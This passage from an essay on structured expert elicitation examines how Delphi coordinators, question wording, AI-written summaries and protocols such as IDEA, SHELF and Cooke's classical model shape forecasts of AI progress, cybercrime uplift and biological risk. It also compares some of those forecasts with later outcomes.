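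People with settled views probably both resisted social pressure and failed to resolve a disagreement in which at least one side is badly wrong. How much each contributed to the low convergence is unknown. The second project recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so its results are weaker evidence about a typical panel, where many members have no firm view and may be easier to move.

### When comments become the next round's questions

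A coordinator can influence a panel without sending back any numbers. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a two-round *Policy Delphi* on European AI governance in 2024. This type of Delphi study aims to map disagreements about policy instead of producing a consensus. The team invited 203 experts, of whom 29 took part: 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both.

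After the first round, the team read the comments several times, grouped them into themes and used the results to write the second questionnaire. Unusually, it did not show the panel the full first-round results and referred only to general findings. Ojanen and colleagues give sensible reasons for this: there was a lot of text, they wanted a range of options rather than conformity, and new members had no earlier answers to refine.

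This limits the pull of the group's median but gives the coordinators more control over the agenda. In the first round, 12 of 22 respondents placed the concentration of power in large US companies among the three most important gaps in Europe's approach. In the second round, the coordinators asked what industrial policy should do "to address the concentration of power in the AI industry" and offered seven options. Respondents who didn't see this concentration as a problem had to answer a question that assumed it was one. They could object in a comment box, but their objections would not appear in the scores.

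In the first round, experts rated new forms of citizen participation as highly desirable, at 4.14 out of 5, yet citizen participation came last when they ranked five priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts prefer technical measures when forced to choose. However, the average ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14, and random ordering would give every item an average of about 3. With 21 people, that is close to a five-way tie. A coordinator who told the next round that citizen participation had "ranked last" would be accurate but would give participants almost no information about the panel's priorities.

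The published appendices contain the questions and scores from both rounds but omit the comments, and the article quotes only some of them. Readers therefore can't check which arguments the coordinators left out. The second round did not repeat the first round's questions, so nobody can measure whether the general findings changed anyone's views. It is unclear how common this level of disclosure is among Delphi studies on AI.

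### A large Delphi study on AI risks

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gave its panel much more to read. It surveyed 272 experts in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings and one another's unedited comments, with a summary above the comments. The supplementary files document this feedback. Panelists could check the summary against the original comments, which Ojanen's panelists could not do.

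It is less clear how many did so. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Suppose 160 experts comment on one risk, and four of them describe a danger the others missed. A summary that includes only points made by at least 5% of the panel, or eight people, will leave that danger out, and a busy expert may not scroll down far enough to find it.

To save time, the study also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This made leaving them unchanged the easiest option, so stable answers in the last round would be weak evidence of settled opinions.

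The main finding of Saeri and colleagues' study was that experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, and the highest average for any risk was 21.5%. The averages differed between risks, so the experts weren't all doing this, but the scale may have raised their answers, just as response scales shifted inflation forecasts. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity definitions could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

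They also disclose that they used language models to help present and summarize the experts' comments, and checked the results. It is unclear from the disclosure whether this includes the summaries the panel read between rounds.

### What tests of AI-assisted Delphi studies measured

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) points out that language models can condense thousands of contributions into an overview, and argues that AI can support deliberation at little extra cost per participant. With machine summaries, a coordinator who now asks only people with unusual answers for their reasons could ask everyone.

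*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) tested a more ambitious version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A human facilitator first chooses trusted sources, and the model summarizes the evidence from them. The facilitator checks the summary before a small panel of senior experts sees it. The experts then rate each statement and explain their ratings. The facilitator sorts the explanations by type of reasoning and decides how much consensus there is.

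In the first of the evaluation's three phases, Gemini reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents on subjects such as insomnia and back pain. The team told it to use only evidence available when the experts did their work, but an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, so its answers may have come partly from the published documents. In the second phase, Gemini and six clinicians rated the same 20 statements about insomnia, and their ratings agreed in direction on 95% of them. In the third, panels of six senior experts answered long questionnaires on endurance and strength training, with Gemini as an extra respondent, and reached consensus on more than 90% of the items.

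None of these phases tested whether machine-written feedback changes experts' answers. The third had only one round, so nobody revised an answer after reading a summary. The 90% figure also depends heavily on the facilitator's judgment. Experts whose ratings differed could still count as in "conditional consensus" if their explanations pointed to shared conditions, and the facilitator decided all the cases in which apparent disagreement turned out to be reconcilable. Speed and Metwally acknowledge that facilitators' framing affects how a panel sees its own views represented. Their method spares the facilitator much of the reading, but the facilitator still controls that framing.

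In other designs, researchers use the model after the panel has given its judgments. In *AI-assisted Real-Time Spatial Delphi*, Calleo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used generative models to turn a panel's judgments about places into images and policy proposals. Output generated from finished answers can't influence those answers, but it may well influence people who read the results. Calleo and Pilla also developed a Real-Time AI Delphi. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the human panel with language models, whose estimates were accurate and calibrated across three benchmarks.

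### Do machine summaries help a forecaster?

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which the readers were also language models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) describes how groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Groups of three different models reduced their error by about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve, perhaps because copies tend to make the same mistakes. The 4% reduction is a little uncertain, because it was significant in only one of the four conditions (p = 0.017) and would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing four.

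Schneider and Schramm had Gemini condense public comments on each question into three short pieces of information, and gave the forecasting models none, some or all of them. The summaries did not significantly improve accuracy. They speculate that condensing the comments lost nuance or made the models overconfident.

The result is less discouraging than it looks. In the mixed groups, full information reduced the error score by 0.038 from 0.567 (standard error 0.039), so the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of about 20% to a slight deterioration. No group of models received the original comments, so it is also unclear whether the comments contained anything useful. If they did not, even a perfect summary would not have helped.

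None of the panels or AI-assisted methods described here randomly assigned human experts to different versions of a coordinator's text, and none compared how machine and human summaries affect experts' answers. Human coordinators have different blind spots, which may partly cancel out across many studies. But if most Delphi teams come to use the same two or three models to write summaries, a tendency to drop unusual arguments would affect all of their panels, and agreement between the studies would look like independent confirmation.

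The earlier proposal to compare two people's summaries could easily include one written by a model. One random group of panelists would read a person's summary, another a model's, and a third the comments alone. Someone outside the team would first list every distinct argument, to show which summary left out more of the minority's points. With 214 experts, each group would have about 71 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly half a standard deviation between two groups. Detecting smaller effects would require a larger panel or repeating the test over several questions.

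## Elicitation methods designed to limit steering

To leave less to the coordinator's judgment, researchers have designed several *protocols*, which are fixed procedures for questioning experts and combining their answers. Three well-established ones are IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model. IDEA averages answers that experts give in private, SHELF has the experts agree on one answer, and Cooke's model gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions. IDEA grew out of work on Australian biosecurity, and researchers have recently used it to estimate how much AI could help criminals.

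### IDEA keeps each estimate private

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Participants first answer alone, then see a graph of everyone's answers under code names and discuss the differences with a facilitator. They then answer again alone, and the coordinator usually averages these second answers.

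In the IDEA protocol, experts estimate a quantity by giving four numbers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the bounds. Giving the bounds first keeps them from anchoring on their own best guess and makes them consider how the true value could be very low or very high. Earlier research found that people were less overconfident when they chose the confidence level themselves. For the probability of a single event, experts omit the fourth number, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

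The coordinator then rescales the ranges to a common level, often 80%, so that people can compare them. Suppose an expert's best guess is that HLMI will arrive in 20 years, with bounds of 10 and 40 years and 60% confidence. The rescaled bounds are

20 − (20 − 10) × 80/60 ≈ 6.7 years and 20 + (40 − 20) × 80/60 ≈ 46.7 years.

These numbers are the coordinator's, not the expert's. Hemming and colleagues encourage experts to correct any that look wrong during the second round, but an expert in a hurry may leave them unchanged.

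IDEA protects against anchors mainly by having experts give a first estimate before they see their colleagues' answers or the coordinator's background data. Under this rule, LEAP's experts would have forecast the share of work hours involving generative AI before learning that the current figure was 2%. The change between their first and second estimates would then have given some idea of how much the 2% figure influenced them, though the discussion would also have contributed to the change.

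The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. In one example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one answered 0.50 or less, but the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. However, much of this improvement came from correcting one extreme answer, and using the median would have given 0.50 or less from the start.

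IDEA does little to limit the effects of wording, because everyone reads the same question before giving a first estimate. Hemming and colleagues advise having at least two outside specialists review the questions, which should catch ambiguity but may miss wording that sways the reviewers too. The facilitator could also steer the experts by choosing which of their differences to discuss.

There is reasonable evidence that the protocol improves accuracy. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which adding a discussion to a standard Delphi process improved the answers, and a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency tested the full protocol. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef that researchers later observed. It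 presents the trial as an example of the protocol improving judgments.

The usual way to pool experts' ranges is to average their lower and upper bounds, which can produce a range that no expert considers likely. If one expert expects HLMI in 10 to 20 years and another in 80 to 90, the pooled range is 45 to 55 years. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that this averaging made panels overconfident. In 18 of 33 studies, the pooled answers were too poorly calibrated for chance to be a likely explanation. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge such evidence but still recommend averaging for now because it is simple and participants understand it.

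### SHELF asks for one shared distribution

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. After some training in expressing uncertainty, each expert privately judges the quantity. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) covers methods for doing this, including naming the quartiles, naming the two values that divide the possibilities into three equally likely parts, and "roulette", in which an expert distributes chips among ranges of values. The experts then discuss their judgments, and a facilitator helps them agree on one distribution for the group.

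The facilitator asks the experts what a *rational impartial observer* who had listened to the whole discussion would believe. The experts don't have to agree about the quantity itself, so a skeptic can accept a higher figure for the group without giving up her own view.

SHELF doesn't require a coordinator to summarize the arguments, because the experts hear them directly, or to pick a formula for combining the answers. But the experts talk face to face, which brings back the pressures that Delphi's anonymity was meant to reduce. A good facilitator can limit these pressures, so the result depends on the facilitator's skill. According to SHELF's official website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to do a competent job.

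The change of format between the private and group stages may also affect the forecast. In the private stage, experts give quartiles, which are the values that match fixed probabilities. For the group stage, O'Hagan teaches experts to agree on how likely the quantity is to fall above or below certain values, which stops them from simply averaging their earlier numbers. For a question about HLMI, this would mean moving from fixed probabilities to fixed years, a change that made the forecast 17 years later in ESPAI. If the group's date came out later than its members' dates, the change of format might explain the whole difference, even if the group's arguments had no effect.

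A single distribution can also hide disagreement among experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final estimate of the risk was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. An observer who trusted both groups equally would put the risk at about 10%, which reasonably summarizes the observer's uncertainty but poorly describes what the participants thought. SHELF studies should therefore publish the experts' private judgments alongside the agreed distribution.

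Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes the protocol as a transparent and reliable way of collecting opinions. Its record is harder to assess than those of the other two protocols because there appears to be no large collection of SHELF results on questions with known answers.

### Cooke's classical model weights experts by their record

In Roger Cooke's model, experts answer two kinds of questions. Some are about the quantity the study needs. The others are test questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will. For every question, each expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that the truth has a 95% chance of falling below.

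These values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the actual shares sᵢ. The mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ),

where an empty bin adds nothing. With N test questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is larger than 2 × N × I. In other words, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

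Suppose there are ten test questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bins. Then

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.044.

Multiplying by 20 gives about 0.89, and a chi-squared variable exceeds that 83% of the time, so the score is 0.83. For an expert whose true values fall 4, 1, 1 and 4, eight of the ten answers are outside ranges that should have contained nine. I is then about 1.36 and 2 × N × I is about 27.3, so the score is about 0.000005.

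| True values in the four bins | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Almost nothing | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Ranges perhaps too wide | 0.55 |
| 1, 8, 1, 0 | Medians nearly always too high | 0.06 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | Ranges far too narrow | 0.000005 |

An expert could get a fairly good calibration score of 0.55 by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores *information*, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and anyone below a calibration threshold gets no weight. Even if the overconfident expert in the last row were twice as informative as the expert in the first row, her weight would be only about 1/80,000 as large.

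Because a formula sets the weights, a confident speaker has no more influence than a quiet one, and the coordinator can't favor the experts whose views seem sensible. The model also gives less weight to a person whose answers on test questions are pushed too high by the question format, as in the third row. But a wording that shifts everyone's answers only on the main question still shifts the weighted average.

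Choosing the test questions also gives the analyst a new way to steer the result. For a panel on AI, questions about benchmark scores would probably favor people who follow the leading labs, while questions about how quickly companies adopt software might favor economists. The analyst could defend either set, and could check how much the choice matters by calculating the weights from each and publishing both results.

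Validation is the model's greatest strength. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, which left plenty of room for weighting to help. In their 2017 paper, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies, but this was an easy test because it used the same questions to set and test the weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still won in 26 studies.

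However, the weighted panels did better because they gave more precise answers. On new questions they were about twice as informative as the unweighted panels, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. For extinction risk, where overconfidence is a serious worry, equal weights could be the better choice. Some evidence also suggests that weighting improves the central estimate. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies in which the truth was closer to the weighted median 74% of the time.

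Cooke's model probably would not help with the disagreement over AI risk. In the XPT, accuracy on near-term questions did not correlate with beliefs about extinction. The model tends to give most of the weight to a few people, so applying it to that panel could replace the group's view with the views of a few members whose beliefs about extinction were no more reliable than anyone else's.

### Two studies of AI-assisted cybercrime

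*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study on malware that used IDEA. Experts read descriptions of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of problems from hacking contests. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware. The organizers gave them a baseline of 25% for the chance without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated.

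Hemming and colleagues would have withheld such a baseline until participants had given their first estimates. Showing it made sense because the study was about how much AI adds to a common starting point. But it probably anchored the answers, since several, including 25.1% and 25.5%, were within one percentage point of it. Giving a second group a baseline of 10% would have shown how much the answers depended on it. Some participants also said they felt inclined to raise their estimate for each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the tasks would have been an easy way to test this.

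The discussion seems to have corrected at least one misunderstanding. For the easiest task, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. The team also discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

The experts worked in two groups. One decided that a model able to solve the harder tasks would help criminals a great deal, and the other thought that contest problems had little bearing on real malware. The published answers from both rounds suggest that discussion was not the main cause of this disagreement. On the fourth task, the groups' average estimates were already 18 percentage points apart before they discussed it (52% and 34%), and 25 points apart afterwards (58% and 33%). Discussion of earlier tasks may have caused some of the initial gap. However, the organizers had not assigned people to groups at random, and by this task one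 group had three members and the other had two, so the difference could easily come from who was in each group.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They answered IDEA's four-part question, which the team chose to reduce overconfidence (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. The experts again saw baselines, and each had to give as many as 50 sets of estimates.

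The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The answer format may partly explain this, since a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of attackers has no obvious limit. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some made much more allowance for being wrong than others.

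Nobody noticed that one question was ambiguous until other researchers repeated the study with language models. The question was about the amount victims pay when they do pay a ransom. Its information sheet gave the average for those victims, $550,000, but also the share of victims who pay, 30%. *Scalable Delphi* reports that most of the models multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, one model's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median.

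At least one human may have made the same mistake. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that an expert whose estimate was three times lower than the baseline had ignored it. They don't name the question, but $165,000 is 3.3 times lower than $550,000. If it was the ransom question, the expert had probably used the baseline but misunderstood it.

This suggests a modest use for language models in elicitation. Before experts see a questionnaire, a coordinator could have several models answer it and explain their reasoning, then read the explanations to see whether the models interpreted any question in different ways. The coordinator would not need to trust the models' estimates. This would be particularly useful for small panels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose 22 participants thought that very few people have deep knowledge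 of both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. They left open whether superforecasters could fill the gap on such technical questions.

### Biological risk and two kinds of new information

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This wording leaves much less room for interpretation than "extremely bad" does. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

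The fivefold increase may be more reliable than either number, because people seem to compare risks more consistently than they judge their size. But people also get a hint from a list of alarming capabilities that their estimate should rise. The institute could test for this by asking one random group only the baseline question and another only the conditional one. If the increase were much smaller between the groups than within one person's answers, the hint would be a likely explanation.

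The Forecasting Research Institute later collected forecasts about Active Site's randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a plan for respondents to state in advance how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. This helps protect against steering, because if a forecast later changes in a way the respondent didn't predict, something other than the trial's results may have influenced it.

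Respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the trial's results. But respondents saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the results themselves. Showing half of the respondents the results first and the forecasts later would have separated the two effects with almost no extra effort.

### Cheaper safeguards

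A coordinator who can't run a full protocol can still randomize the wording and report the results for each version separately. This works well for a survey as large as ESPAI but poorly for a small panel of specialists. With 20 experts divided between two wordings, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The coordinator of a small panel would do better to test the wordings beforehand on several hundred less specialized people. The coordinator could then drop any question whose answers depend heavily on the phrasing, or give the experts both versions and ask them to explain any difference in their answers.

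Gene Rowe and George Wright, whose experiment compared reasons with statistics as feedback, published principles for Delphi studies in 2001. They recommend balanced questions without emotive terms or irrelevant information, and feedback that gives the average or median along with reasons from all panelists. Collecting reasons from everyone would remove the extra work for dissenters, although the evidence on whether reasons improve accuracy is mixed. Rowe and Wright also recommend weighting everyone equally, but Cooke's results cast doubt on this when good test questions exist.

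Their most useful advice for AI surveys may be to check whether each person's answers are coherent. If an ESPAI respondent gives a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years, researchers could later ask her how many years it will take for the chance to reach 30%. If she says ten, she has contradicted herself, and researchers could show her both answers. She would then have to choose between them, though this would not reveal which is better. ESPAI instead gives the two types of question to different groups and averages their answers.

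Publishing the exact feedback lets outsiders look for missing arguments and lets another team repeat the round with a different summary. Keeping the first-round answers is even easier. Hemming and colleagues plot both rounds on one graph. The first-round answers were useful in the malware study because, without them, the discussion would have seemed to cause all of the disagreement.

First answers also give a better idea than final ones of how uncertain a panel is. In *Scalable Delphi*'s version of the ransomware study, models playing different experts began 2.4 percentage points apart on average and finished 0.5 points apart. Different underlying models playing the same expert stayed more than four points apart. Feedback removed most of the visible disagreement within each panel but left the differences between panels almost unchanged. Human panels may behave differently, but checking this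 requires their first-round answers as well as their final ones.

### Checking AI forecasts against outcomes

These safeguards don't show whether a panel's forecasts are right, so it makes sense to include some questions whose answers will be known soon. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most respondents followed the newsletter or social media account of the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

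| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
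| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with the largest error on Cybench. The revenue forecasts were much worse, and an anchor may be part of the reason. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but this included an outdated figure for OpenAI, and the correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. If forecasters reasoned in multiples of current revenue, the outdated figure could explain about 40% of the error. The rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

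The survey also updated some of its reference figures several weeks after opening, when OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores. The figure for SWE-Bench Verified rose from 55% to about 72%. Comparing forecasts from before and after the change would be a rough test of anchoring, although later respondents had also had more time to hear about o3.

In LEAP's fourth survey, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported soon afterwards that GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

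The benchmark's problems change each quarter, so scores from different sets are not strictly comparable. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and 14% would have meant about two. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, but none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2's result was still a large improvement for a single model, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about a panel's overall judgment.

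Still, it fits a wider pattern, since the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review were more accurate, perhaps because they were unusually optimistic about AI or were answering about a different year.

### Why good short-term scores may not carry over

People can predict benchmark scores well and still disagree about what the scores mean. In Epoch AI's review, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The accuracy of their forecasts for 2025 therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either group's timeline. Some people expect a long wait for HLMI because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things, not because they expect low scores.

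Short-term questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because one unexpectedly good model can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. Scoring ESPAI's milestones has the same problem.

For extinction risk, the probabilities are often too small to test in this way. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events will happen, and the second will then look slightly better. Telling them apart reliably would take several hundred questions about rare, unrelated events that resolve quickly.

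Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly may have little to do with long-run risk, and those that matter most may take decades to resolve. They suggest using clusters of early warning signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the other signs. For AI, a cluster might include a benchmark score, a change in employment and a serious accident. This should work better than a dozen benchmarks, but someone still has to judge which signs are relevant before anyone knows the outcome, and people who disagree about AI risk are likely to disagree about that too.
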